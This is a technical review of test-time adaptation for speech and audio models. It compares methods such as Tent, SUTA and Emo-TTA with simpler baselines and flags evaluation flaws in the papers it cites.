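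| Test set | ResNet-50, unadapted | Norm | Tent | TTT, before and after | CoNMix, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST | 67.9% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 66.5%, 53.9% | 41.4%, 6.4% |
| SpeechCommands, official split | 33.1% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 7.8%, 9.2% | 11.5%, 8.5% |
| SpeechCommands, random split | 26.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 8.9%, 9.4% | 12.8%, 9.4% |

On the official SpeechCommands test set, Tent, Norm and TTT all did worse than their source models with every noise at both levels. The entropy loss can't be the main reason for Tent's failure, because Norm has no entropy loss and did even worse. The noise can't be the main reason either, because Tent and Norm both helped when the researchers drew the test clips at random from the SpeechCommands training set.

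Shao and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference in distribution between the two test sets, but they don't say what the difference is. One possibility is the order of the clips. If all recordings of one word arrive together, each batch contains little else, and normalising by the batch removes some of what distinguishes that word. Shuffling the clips and repeating the test would show whether this happened.

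CoNMix lowered the error in every condition, but the comparison favours it. It used a larger network that was usually more accurate even before adaptation. The researchers also chose a version of its pseudo-label loss for each dataset by measuring which one helped, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

The same group then built a broader benchmark, *DHAuDS* (Shao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), by corrupting clips from four collections: spoken commands, vocal sounds such as coughs, city sounds, and recordings from coral reefs. It has seven kinds of corruption (white noise, four sets of background recordings, changes of tempo and changes of pitch), each at two levels. For the noises, the benchmark randomly draws a type and an SNR between 5 and 7 dB for each clip. The harder level has more types of noise, but its background recordings are slightly quieter on average.

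A model adapts on one corrupted copy of the test clips, and the researchers score it on a second copy with fresh noise. The model therefore can't benefit from fitting the particular noise in each clip, although it has already processed the underlying sounds.

They compared Tent, TTN (which, like Norm, recomputes the batch statistics) and a loss based on CoNMix. The results below are for the easier level. Results for city sounds are F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections. Results for reef sounds are AUROC scores, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

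| Collection | Model | Unadapted | TTN | Tent | CoNMix-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, accuracy | AMAuT | 82.9% | 86.3% | 31.8% | 88.9% |
| Spoken commands, accuracy | PANNs | 74.8% | 23.6% | 3.9% | 80.9% |
| Vocal sounds, accuracy | AMAuT | 78.4% | 85.8% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Vocal sounds, accuracy | PANNs | 79.7% | 59.2% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| City sounds, F1 | AMAuT | 56.5% | 65.7% | 41.1% | 68.8% |
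| City sounds, F1 | PANNs | 71.2% | 81.3% | 54.1% | 84.1% |
| Reef sounds, AUROC | AMAuT | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Reef sounds, AUROC | PANNs | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Tent scored below the source model in 14 of 16 combinations of model, collection and level, and TTN did so in 4 of 16. The CoNMix-based loss did not score below the source model in any of its 24 combinations. It was tested in more combinations because it also runs on HuBERT, which lacks the batch normalisation that Tent and TTN need.

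On city and reef sounds, new batch statistics helped both models considerably, but Tent's entropy updates then made them perform worse than they had without adaptation. On SpeechCommands V1, by contrast, the batch statistics alone caused the harm. A developer who finds that Tent fails should therefore test the statistics-only version before attributing the failure to the entropy loss.

CoNMix discourages the model from giving every clip the same label by maximising the nuclear norm of the table of predictions, which is the sum of the table's singular values. With two clips and two classes, the norm is 1.41 if the model assigns both clips to class A with certainty, and 2 if it assigns one clip to each class with certainty. Each prediction has zero entropy in both cases, but maximising the norm favours the second. The DHAuDS version adds a penalty when predictions differ between copies of a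 clip shifted left and right in time.

Shao and colleagues also argue that tests with one fixed noise make adaptation look too good. In all nine comparisons, the CoNMix-based loss improved accuracy more with station noise at 5 dB than with mixed noises. But the unadapted models were also less accurate with the station noise in all nine, which left more errors to remove. HuBERT's accuracy on vocal sounds rose from 70.7% to 91.7% with the station noise and from 78.8% to 91.4% with the mixture, so its final accuracy was almost the same.

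### Eleven methods for recognising emotion

*Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, which appeared in January 2026, compares 11 methods on two databases. IEMOCAP contains scripted and improvised conversations between ten speakers, recorded in pairs. In RAVDESS, 24 actors speak the same two sentences with different emotions. The researchers trained classifiers based on wav2vec 2.0 and tested the methods on three tasks: adapting to new speakers from the same database, moving from scripted to improvised speech, and moving from one database to the other.

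Six methods use gradients to lower entropy: Tent, SAR, SUTA, DSUTA, CEA and EATA, which is a more selective version of Tent. AWMC and CoTTA train on pseudo-labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. The other three methods need no gradients.

T3A changes only the final step of classification. The last layer in effect holds one reference vector, or prototype, for each class, and the model predicts the class whose prototype best matches the clip's vector. T3A takes the new clips with the most confident predictions, averages their vectors within each predicted class, and uses these averages as the new prototypes. For example, the average for clips predicted to be angry becomes the prototype for anger.

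LAME leaves the model unchanged and revises its predictions for a batch. The revised predictions should stay close to the originals and be similar for clips with similar vectors. If most of a clip's neighbours are labelled "sad", its own prediction moves towards sad, whether or not those labels are correct.

FOA adjusts its input vectors with the same gradient-free search as E-BATS. Its loss is the entropy plus a measure of how far the mean and spread of the model's internal features differ from their values on source data.

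The accuracies were:

| Method | New speakers, IEMOCAP | New speakers, RAVDESS | Scripted to improvised | IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | RAVDESS to IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Tent | 66.6% | 72.5% | 50.8% | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| SAR | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.5% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| EATA | 66.6% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 37.8% | 49.9% |
| SUTA | 66.6% | 70.7% | 48.3% | 31.1% | 48.9% |
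| DSUTA | 66.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 30.5% | 50.1% |
| CEA | 66.6% | 73.3% | 49.9% | 31.6% | 50.1% |
| CoTTA | 66.7% | 69.6% | 51.1% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| AWMC | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| T3A | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.1% | 43.8% | 50.2% |
| LAME | 67.2% | 70.4% | 51.5% | 28.7% | 49.6% |
| FOA | 67.6% | 73.8% | 51.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |

The eight methods that use entropy gradients or pseudo-labels mostly make no difference or make results worse. Only CEA gains more than 0.2 points, and only on new RAVDESS speakers. SUTA and DSUTA, which worked well for speech recognition, lose about seven points in transfer between IEMOCAP and RAVDESS.

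The researchers call the gradient-free methods the most promising, but how promising they are depends on the method. T3A gains six points in one column and at most 0.2 in the others. FOA improves on the source model in three of five columns. Between IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, T3A, LAME and FOA average 37.8% accuracy, the same as the source model. The researchers chose each method's settings by grid search, which presumably relied on labels.

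### Does ambiguity explain the failures?

The researchers' explanation is that entropy and pseudo-label losses assume one confident answer, whereas a voice may be both sad and angry. Their data do little to support this. LAME had the worst result in the table even though it doesn't minimise entropy, while FOA, which does, often helped. T3A, which depends on confident single labels even more directly, made the largest gain.

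The difference between the databases also counts against unclear labels as the explanation. RAVDESS actors performed a specified emotion, so its labels should be clearer than those for IEMOCAP's improvised conversations. Yet SUTA lost 6.7 points when moving to RAVDESS and 1.1 when moving to IEMOCAP. Tent also failed on spoken commands in DHAuDS, where labels such as "left" and "right" are not in dispute.

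A better explanation is that the source model was only 37.8% accurate, so making its predictions more confident mainly reinforced mistakes. Several methods then seem to have moved towards giving every clip the same label, judging by their F1 scores. F1, averaged over the four emotions that the databases share, fell from 26.7% for the source model to 16.3% for SUTA, 14.9% for DSUTA and 12.3% for LAME. A classifier that gave every clip the same label and matched LAME's accuracy of 28.7% would score about 11%.

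T3A is less prone to this because it keeps a separate prototype for each emotion and leaves the encoder unchanged. Ambiguity may still worsen the problem, but it isn't needed to explain these results.

### Matching sounds to text labels

Contrastive audio-language models can classify sounds into classes they were not trained on. CLAP, the model that scores transcripts in ASR-TRA, has one encoder for sound and one for text, both trained to give a recording and its description similar vectors. A user writes each label as a phrase, such as "This is a happy sound", and the model chooses the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the clip's.

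CLAP's classifications are sensitive to wording and noise. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models*, raised its accuracy on vocal sounds from 65.7% to 75.3% just by averaging four phrasings. Vo, Zaheer and Park (2026), in *Drift-Augmented Scoring*, found that noise at 0 dB lowered CLAP's scores on standard tests by 12 to 30 points.

The incoming clips can show where the sounds of each class actually lie, which may be some distance from the text. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Emo-TTA*, used this to improve emotion recognition one clip at a time:

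1. Set the mean vector for each emotion to the vector of its text label.
2. For a new clip, estimate the probability γ of each emotion from the clip's distance to the means.
3. Move each mean towards the clip's vector F, by an amount that depends on γ and on CLAP's confidence.
4. Update the estimates of how common each emotion is and how widely the vectors spread.
5. Add a score from these statistics, multiplied by 0.2, to CLAP's original score, and choose the highest total.

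The alternation between estimating labels and updating statistics is called expectation-maximisation (EM). The rule for the mean is

new mean = (N × old mean + w × γ × F) / (N + w × γ)

where N is the amount of evidence so far and w = e^(−4.5H), with H the entropy of CLAP's prediction. If H is 0.1, the weight is 0.64. If CLAP finds four emotions equally likely, H is 1.39 and the weight is only 0.002, so the clip has almost no effect.

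Early clips have a large effect on the mean. With four emotions, N starts at 0.25. A first clip with a weight of 0.64 and a γ of 0.8 adds 0.51 to N, so the mean moves 67% of the way toward that clip. A second such clip moves it 40% of the remaining way. A confident mistake at the start of a stream could therefore keep harming later predictions, although CLAP's original score still counts in every decision.

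With the better of two audio encoders, Emo-TTA raised average accuracy across six datasets from 32.6% to 40.5%. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points on CREMA-D and 11.9 on RAVDESS. On MELD, which consists of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, it rose by only 1.6 points to 20.2%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four emotions.

Shi and colleagues also tested the method on three of the collections with parts of it switched off. The full version averaged 40.1%. Keeping the means at the text vectors lowered the average only to 38.4%, and keeping the spread fixed lowered it to 33.6%. Most of the benefit evidently came from learning which directions in the vectors vary widely among the new clips, so that the method could give those directions less weight.

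### Batches, rare classes and single clips

Zhou and Wang applied a simpler form of EM to whole batches of everyday sounds. Their method averages the clips assigned to each class, then re-estimates the labels by giving equal weight to those averages and to CLAP's original probabilities. It repeats this three times. Once CLAP has computed the vectors, processing 2,000 clips takes about 15 milliseconds on one processor core.

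Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 94.3% on ESC-50, which has 50 classes, and from 73.8% to 81.8% on UrbanSound8K, which has ten. The method reliably improved accuracy when a batch contained more than about 2.5 clips per class, though the gain grew little beyond five. Below about 1.5, it reduced accuracy because each average was based on one or two clips that might have the wrong label. The largest drop was 2.1 points, for a batch of 32 clips with 50 possible classes.

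The gain on ESC-50 fell from 4.9 to 3.1 points when the classes were imbalanced, with the most common class 20 times as frequent as the rarest. The rarer half of the classes still improved more than the more common half.

Zhou and Wang also tried spreading labels between neighbouring clips, much as LAME does. In batches of 64, this lowered accuracy on ESC-50 from 89.1% to 87.5%. Only 12% of a clip's eight nearest neighbours in those batches shared its class, which is close to the most that such a small batch allows. LAME probably failed on RAVDESS for a different reason. A batch of 32 clips has about eight for each of four emotions, so there were enough neighbours with the same emotion, but the vectors may have grouped the clips by actor or sentence instead.

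Adaptation helps little if the model can barely distinguish the classes to begin with. On recordings of places such as parks and metro stations, CLAP was right 11.7% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and the method raised this to only 13.1%.

A device that handles one clip at a time can instead use a correction derived entirely from text. Vo and colleagues compare the text vectors for phrases such as "a dog" and "a dog with background noise" to estimate how noise shifts each class's vector. They then raise a class's score slightly when the clip's vector points in the direction of that shift. At 0 dB, this raised accuracy on UrbanSound8K from 54.8% to 59.2%. The correction never learns from incoming audio, so it isn't test-time adaptation, but it also can't drift or collapse.

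### Wildlife recordings

A forest recording may contain several bird species or none, so a wildlife classifier usually makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each species. This makes entropy minimisation riskier than it is for a classifier whose probabilities must add up to 1, because the separate probabilities can all fall together. Lowering the probability that a species is present from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the entropy of that prediction from 0.33 nats to 0.06. If noise has pushed every probability below 0.5, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to predict that no birds are present.

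Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023) observed this collapse in their paper *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*. They trained a classifier on recordings made with microphones aimed at individual birds, then adapted it to recordings from unattended microphones in six places. They used 75% of the new recordings for adaptation and the rest for testing. Their main measure, mean average precision, is high when the model ranks the species present above the others.

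Tent lowered the score in all six places, for example from 51.8% to 32.4% in Hawaii. Recomputing only the batch statistics also lowered it everywhere. Training on pseudo-labels raised the score by 8.2 points in the region that the researchers used for tuning but lowered it by 23.8 in Hawaii, which shows the danger of choosing settings in one place and using them in another.

To test whether overlapping birds caused the failures, the researchers kept only recordings with a single labelled bird and made the probabilities add up to 1. Pseudo-labels then helped in all six places. Tent helped in two but still failed badly in the other four, with accuracy in the Sierra Nevada falling from 29.9% to 7.3%. Allowing several species per recording was therefore only part of the problem. Each place also has its own small selection of the thousands of species in the training data, an extreme case of label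 shift.

Their own method, NOTELA, improved mean average precision in all six places, from 51.8% to 65.5% in Hawaii, for example. It trains the model on pseudo-labels while randomly switching off parts of the network, and it favours similar pseudo-labels for clips with similar internal vectors. Comparing similar clips evidently helped here, unlike in LAME's case, perhaps because the bird classifier's vectors still grouped recordings by species.

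### Detecting synthetic speech

A detector of synthetic speech gives each clip a score and accepts it as genuine if the score is above a threshold. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. Finding that threshold requires labeled clips, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

Zhou and Wang (2026) report in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that a leading fake-speech detector had an EER of 0.21% on the benchmark it was built for and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection from other sources. With the threshold from the original benchmark, however, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild, and the average of its error rates on genuine and fake speech was 39.5%.

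They tried seven corrections that need no labels. Several only rescale or shift the scores, which can't change the EER because the clips stay in the same order. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics left the EER at 11.2%. A technique from speaker verification, which adjusts each score by comparing it with those of similar clips, raised the EER to 60.2%. In speaker verification the comparison clips all come from impostors, but here a fake's nearest neighbours were mostly other fakes, so the adjustment removed the difference the detector relies on.

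Moving the threshold was more useful, but only with a suitable mix of genuine and fake clips. One correction treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a new threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of clips are genuine, this cut the average error from 39.5% to 24.4%. In another collection, 96% of clips are fake, so at least five in six of the clips it treated as genuine were fake. The corrected detector accepted every clip as genuine, and its average error rose from 17.1% to 50%.

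A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help more. In *Meta-Learning Approaches for Improving Detection of Unseen Speech Deepfakes*, Kukanov, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) cut the EER on In-the-Wild from 21.7% to 10.4% using 96 of its samples. Their detector started from a much higher EER, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that labelling about a hundred clips is worth considering before trying any label-free correction.

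### A check before using entropy minimisation

A developer needs only about 200 labelled clips to check whether a task suits entropy minimisation. The clips need to come from the new conditions, in the order and class mix in which they normally arrive.

1. Compare the source model's accuracy with that of always choosing the most common class. If the two are close, adaptation has almost nothing to build on.
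2. Sort the clips by entropy and compare the more confident half with the rest. Accuracies of 90% and 60% would be encouraging. With 40% and 36%, most of the confident predictions are wrong, and updates will reinforce them.
3. Count the predicted classes in the confident half. If one class accounts for most of them but is much rarer among the true labels, adaptation is likely to spread that label further.
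4. Count the clips per class in a typical batch. Zhou and Wang's figure of 2.5 comes from a different method, but it is a reasonable warning level.
5. Make one small entropy update on a batch, without using its labels. Then measure the average of −ln p for the correct label, on the same clips, before and after. Restore the source model and repeat this on other batches.

The last step is the most direct. If entropy falls while the average for the correct label rises on most batches, the loss is pushing the model in the wrong direction, and more updates will probably make it worse. If both fall, a longer trial is worthwhile.

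For emotions, several listeners should label each clip. The developer can then run the last step separately on clips where the listeners agree and clips where they disagree. If the updates help only where the listeners agree, ambiguity is an obstacle for that task. If the updates fail on both groups, the problem has another cause, and more careful labeling won't fix it.

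## Testing whether adaptation helped and whether something simpler would do

A quick check on 200 clips can rule adaptation out, but it isn't enough to justify putting adaptation into a product. A developer also has to compare adaptation with other uses of the same time and memory, such as running a larger model or considering more candidate transcripts. Published papers make only some of these comparisons, and several contain errors that make their numbers hard to use.

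### What a fair test needs

The developer should first divide the labelled recordings into two sets that share no speakers or places. One set is for choosing settings, such as the size and number of updates. The other should stay unused until every choice is final, because each look at its transcripts makes the developer more likely to pick a setting that suits that set by luck.

Every method should then process the same recordings within the same limits on time and memory. Ten gradient updates take about as much computation as 30 ordinary runs, so a source model that runs once and takes the most probable output is a weak baseline. The test should include it, along with the best alternative that fits in the time adaptation would take.

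For each clip, the developer can subtract one method's errors from the other's, then resample whole speakers to get a confidence interval for the difference. This interval is usually narrower than the interval for either method's word error rate (WER), because a hard clip tends to be hard for both methods.

The results should give a separate WER for each condition, including speech like the training data. On clean audiobooks, Dong and colleagues found that AWMC raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Base from 8.6% to 9.5% and EATA raised it to 14.1%. DSUTA's WER was 10 points lower than SUTA's in the heaviest noise tested but 1.7 points higher on clean speech. At those rates, DSUTA would make fewer errors than SUTA on a mixture of the two only if more than about 15% of the words were in heavy noise.

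### Settings chosen on the test data

Lin and colleagues tuned SUTA on noisy audiobook speech from a LibriSpeech test set and reported an improvement from 24.4% to 16.7% on the same data. Their results for clean speech and lighter noise use the same sentences, so they aren't fully independent of the tuning either. Liu and colleagues tuned CEA on that noisy LibriSpeech data and also reported results on it. Kim and colleagues tuned SGEM on CHiME-3 and also reported results on it.

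How much this matters depends on how sensitive the method is to its settings. In the DSUTA study, Lin and colleagues tried different settings on the long stream of changing noise, one of the streams they report results for. The WERs ranged from 35.5% to 38.5%, all well below the 43.2% for DSUTA without resets. Even the worst of these settings would have supported the same conclusion, though with a smaller improvement.

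Wu and colleagues' results for Phi-4-Multimodal depend more on the choice of settings. The best of 12 combinations of confidence threshold and number of steps cut WER from 5.8% to 5.0%, but the average over all 12 was 5.3%. A developer who picked a combination at random could expect about two-thirds of the best combination's gain.

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem with Whisper by using only Common Voice for tuning.

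### Numbers that don't match between papers

CHiME-3 appears in most papers on adapting recognisers, but the same source model, wav2vec 2.0 Base, has three different starting points:

| Study | Source model | With SUTA | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUTA, 2022 | 31.2% | 25.0% | 20% |
| DSUTA, 2024 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 22% |
| E-BATS, 2025 | 34.2% | 26.8% | 22% |

The 2022 study used the official enhanced recordings, which already have some of the noise removed, and the 2024 study left out clips longer than 20 seconds. SUTA's relative improvement is nearly the same each time, but comparing absolute figures across papers is misleading. E-BATS reached 24.0% in its own study, which looks worse than SUTA's 23.3% in the DSUTA study, but it was almost three points better than SUTA when Dong and colleagues ran both on the same recordings.

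A comparison can be unfair even when the starting error rates match. Tent's results are mixed in Gaussian noise, as they are on CHiME-3. It lowers the error rate from 24.4% to 19.7% in Liu and colleagues' paper, but only from 24.4% to 24.1% in Dong and colleagues'. A new method could look much better than Tent simply because its developers hadn't tuned Tent properly.

Noise labels are another source of confusion. The paper whose 10 dB noise Lin and colleagues traced to 5 dB was Kim and colleagues' SGEM study. WERs for the unadapted model support the correction:

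| Noise | Lin, 0 dB | Lin, 5 dB | Lin, 10 dB | Kim, labelled 10 dB | Liu, labelled 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 63.7% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 28.1% | 65.0% |
| Shutting door | 29.7% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 29.7% |
| Typing | 42.4% | 25.8% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 44.4% |

Liu and colleagues' figures labelled 10 dB are identical to Kim and colleagues' for these noises, so they probably have the same fault. However, their 0 dB figures agree with Lin and colleagues', which suggests the labels are double the true values rather than 5 dB too high. The decibel formula multiplies the logarithm by 10 for a ratio of powers and by 20 for a ratio of amplitudes. Code that confused the two could turn 10 dB into 5 dB and −10 dB into −5 dB while leaving 0 dB unchanged.

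A 5 dB error in the signal-to-noise ratio can change which method performs better. With air-conditioner noise at 5 dB, Lin and colleagues measured word error rates of 16.0% for DSUTA and 17.4% for SUTA. At 10 dB, SUTA did better, with 10.6% against 11.5% for DSUTA.

Arithmetic mistakes can also distort comparisons. Liu and colleagues give the source model's average error rate as 31.6%, but it should be 36.1%. They therefore calculate that their own method, CEA, at 24.8%, improves on the source model by 21.5%, when the correct figure is about 31%. The mistake also makes SAR, at 33.1%, look worse than no adaptation, when it was three points better.

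### Using a more robust model

Liu and colleagues' comparison of adapted wav2vec 2.0 Base with the similarly sized Whisper-Base covers five levels of Gaussian noise. These are the WERs on audiobooks, together with those for the larger wav2vec 2.0:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, unadapted | 13.9% | 24.4% | 39.5% | 54.5% | 75.7% |
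| wav2vec 2.0 Base with CEA | 10.7% | 16.2% | 24.0% | 34.1% | 56.5% |
| Whisper-Base, multilingual | 20.7% | 25.6% | 30.1% | 36.6% | 50.3% |
| Whisper-Base, English only | 13.9% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 26.6% | 36.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, unadapted | 5.0% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 24.9% | 46.9% |

Adaptation raises the level at which Whisper becomes the better choice. The English-only Whisper matches the unadapted wav2vec 2.0 Base at level 1 and beats it at every higher level. Against the adapted model, the English-only Whisper wins only from level 3 up, and the multilingual Whisper wins only at level 5. The test favours wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on audiobooks, and Whisper might compare better on telephone calls or meetings.

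As the last row shows, Wav2vec 2.0 Large without adaptation beat the adapted Base model at every noise level, by about 10 points in the heaviest noise. It also did better on singing, with a WER of 38.8% against 50.1%. A developer who has room for the Large model should start with it and then test whether adaptation helps further. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adapting the Large model lowered WER at noise level 3 from 14.6% to 9.7%.

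The 2022 SUTA study makes a similar comparison between wav2vec 2.0 Base adapted with SUTA and RASR, an unadapted recogniser with 36 Transformer layers instead of 12. RASR had a slightly lower WER on Common Voice (29.9% against 31.2%), but the adapted model did better on TED talks (11.9% against 13.0%). Models trained on labelled data from each collection did far better than either, with WERs of 15.4% on Common Voice and 5.6% on the talks. On CHiME-3 the gap was even larger, at 5.8% against 25.0% for SUTA. These models differ in more than their training data, but fine-tuning is still worth testing if someone can transcribe recordings from the new conditions.

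### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Adapting a larger model could be pointless if it already handles the noise well. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sizes of Whisper on audiobooks with Gaussian noise at 10 dB. The adapted figures are for their beam-search version:

| Whisper | Unadapted | Adapted | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 37.4% | 33.2% | 4.2 | 11% |
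| Base | 27.4% | 23.2% | 4.2 | 15% |
| Small | 16.5% | 14.6% | 1.9 | 12% |
| Large | 8.5% | 7.6% | 1.0 | 11% |

Adaptation removes nearly the same share of errors in large models as in small ones. However, as models grow, the absolute reduction shrinks from over four points to one, and each update takes more compute.

Each unadapted model also beats the adapted model one size below it. Whisper-Small has just over three times as many parameters as Whisper-Base, so running it once should take much less compute than ten rounds of updates with 16 candidate transcripts each. Adapting the smaller model makes sense mainly when the developer can't switch to the larger one, for example because its weights don't fit in memory, though in that case backpropagation through the smaller model may not fit either.

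Liu and colleagues also found that CEA still helps larger CTC models. Over the five levels of Gaussian noise, it reduced errors by an average of 32% for wav2vec 2.0 Base and 29% for Large. On singing, Large gained slightly more than Base, 20% compared with 17%. The researchers suggest that large models have little left to correct in light noise, but can adapt more effectively when the shift is severe.

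These models date from 2020 to 2022. Newer recognisers such as Qwen3-ASR may make fewer errors for adaptation to correct, so a gain measured on wav2vec 2.0 Base may not carry over to them.

### Searching harder for the transcript

Beam search needs no weight updates and comes with most speech toolkits. Huang and colleagues compared it with adaptation on two randomly chosen conditions from each of their three collections. Beam search kept 16 candidates, the same number as the adaptation method used at each step:

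| Recordings | Whisper-Base, greedy | Beam search only | Adapted, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 10 dB | 27.4% | 24.7% | 23.2% |
| Typing noise, 10 dB | 17.8% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| Korean accent in English | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Spanish accent in English | 18.3% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| Italian | 32.9% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| Polish | 25.3% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

On Polish, beam search alone beats adaptation by more than a point. Adaptation is better in the other five rows, but beam search alone provides about 40% to 60% of the improvement. Comparing adaptation only with greedy decoding therefore makes it look roughly twice as useful as it is to someone who already uses beam search.

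Huang and colleagues give no beam-search figure for Whisper-Large, so beam search alone might also achieve some of the one-point gain reported for that size. They decode the adapted model greedily, so the table doesn't show whether beam search after adaptation would do better still.

### Adding a language model

In the SUTA-LM study, Huang and colleagues combined wav2vec 2.0 Base with a 4-gram language model, which predicts each word from the three before it. Averaging their results by type of recording gives:

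| Recordings | Source model | Language model only | SUTA only | SUTA, then language model | SUTA-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten noises at 10 dB | 32.0% | 26.2% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Six accents | 23.3% | 17.2% | 19.1% | 18.6% | 16.7% |
| TED talks | 13.0% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 11.5% | 11.0% |
| CHiME-3 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 23.1% | 22.4% |

SUTA works better than the language model on noisy speech, but on accents and TED talks the language model alone works better, and applying SUTA first makes the language model's output worse. This fits what each method can correct, since one change to the front end can counter a steady noise, whereas an accent may change only certain sounds, which the language model can often resolve from the words that usually go together.

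SUTA-LM does best in every row. It stops updating once three further acceptable versions do not improve the language model's score, which makes it more than twice as fast as running SUTA for 20 steps and then applying the language model.

The advantage of adding adaptation to a language model nearly disappears with a stronger recogniser. On six of the datasets, HuBERT Large had a WER of 19.4% on its own, 16.9% with SUTA, 16.4% with the language model, and 16.2% with either SUTA-LM or the simple sequence. For a gain of 0.2 points, few developers would want to maintain code that changes the model during use.

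Singing is an exception. Liu and colleagues found that a language model lowered WER by 4.8 points for wav2vec 2.0 Base and 1.2 points for Large, while CEA with greedy decoding lowered it by 10.0 and 7.6 points. The language model was trained on speech data, so it may have been poorly suited to lyrics.

The strength of this baseline also varies between papers. On CHiME-3, Kim and colleagues' language model removed 5% of the source model's errors, while Huang and colleagues' removed 11%. The two groups used different 4-gram models and gave them different weights. A developer should tune the language model's weight for the unadapted recogniser as carefully as the settings for adaptation.

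*LI-TTA*, which trains the recogniser on a language model's corrections, gets them from OpenChat 3.5, a general-purpose model. The total loss is

loss = A + λ × C, where λ = A / (A + C)

Here A is SGEM's loss and C is the CTC loss for the correction. Suppose A is 0.5. If the recogniser gives the correction a fairly high probability and C is also 0.5, λ is 0.5. If the correction fits the audio badly and C is 2, λ falls to 0.2. This gives some protection against corrections that read well but don't match the audio. In one successful case, SGEM output "car go" where the speaker said "cargo", and LI-TTA produced the right word.

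Across 11 datasets, the average WER was 39.2% for wav2vec 2.0 without adaptation, 31.7% with SGEM and 30.2% with LI-TTA. Across six accents, the averages were 17.4%, 14.4% and 13.1%, in the same order. But about half of LI-TTA's average improvement over SGEM on the 11 datasets comes from one noise, airport announcements, where LI-TTA's WER was 24.6% and SGEM's was 32.45%. SGEM's figure is identical to the unadapted model's, but Kim and colleagues had found that SGEM reduced WER on that noise from 40.9% to 30.7%, so the 32.45% may be a copying error. Without that noise, LI-TTA's average lead over SGEM falls from 1.4 points to 0.8.

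The choice of test data also favours LI-TTA. The researchers prioritised test sets whose correct transcripts were fairly predictable for the language model GPT-2, with a perplexity below 70. Real dictation contains names, fragments and abrupt changes of subject, which a language model is more likely to "correct" wrongly. The comparison omits the simplest use of OpenChat, which is to show the user its corrected transcript without updating the recogniser. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the weight updates contribute.

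### Cleaning the audio first

One alternative to adaptation is to remove noise before recognition, which leaves the recogniser unchanged. Wu and colleagues tried putting a pre-trained denoiser in front of Phi-4-Multimodal, but dropped it because it made the results consistently worse. They give no figures or explanation. The cause may be that denoisers can remove quiet consonants along with the noise and leave artificial sounds that were absent from the recogniser's training data.

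One result for one model doesn't rule the approach out. In the 2022 SUTA study, adaptation still removed a fifth of the errors on CHiME-3 recordings that had already been enhanced, so cleaning and adaptation can also work together.

The denoiser can itself adapt, as in *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior*, from September 2026, which relies on a second model of clean speech. The paper scores the sound with DNSMOS, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate it from 1 to 5. Without adaptation, the enhancement model raised the overall quality score from 2.22 to 3.09 on 600 real noisy recordings.

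Adaptation then added either 0.18 or 0.05, depending on how the researchers chose the number of steps. They got 0.18 by scoring the output after every second step with DNSMOS, the same metric they report, and keeping the best version of each recording. They got 0.05 by predicting the number of steps in advance from the enhanced sound. They had fitted this predictor to the results for those same recordings, so three other datasets provide a fairer test, and the gains there were 0.07, 0.00 and 0.03.

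The method helped most when the unadapted model left noise in its output, and it could harm output that was already clean. A product could therefore skip adaptation when the second model rates the output as likely to be clean speech. Too many adaptation steps also reduced quality on average.

Speech that sounds better is not always recognised more accurately. On one dataset, adaptation slightly raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser run on the enhanced speech. For transcription, the developer should judge a denoiser by the WER of the recogniser that will receive its output, and use DNSMOS only when a person will listen.

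### A decision procedure

The simplest remedies should come first, and each later one should improve on the best system so far. All choices in steps 1 to 6 are based only on the tuning set.

1. Measure the source model in each condition, including ordinary speech. Count wrong, missing and extra words separately. If many words are missing, check the voice activity detector before doing anything else.
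2. Try the most robust recogniser that fits the device's memory and time limits. If it meets the target, stop.
3. Add beam search and, where the system supports it, a language model. Tune the language model's weight on the unadapted recogniser.
4. Try a denoiser, and keep it only if WER falls in the noisy conditions without rising in the quiet ones.
5. If transcribed recordings from the new conditions are available, fine-tune a copy of the model on some of them. This is likely to be the better choice when the conditions are known in advance and stay the same.
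6. Add episodic adaptation to the best system from the earlier steps, with the same decoding. Test continual adaptation only if recordings arrive in long runs with a shared cause of difficulty, and keep them in their original order.
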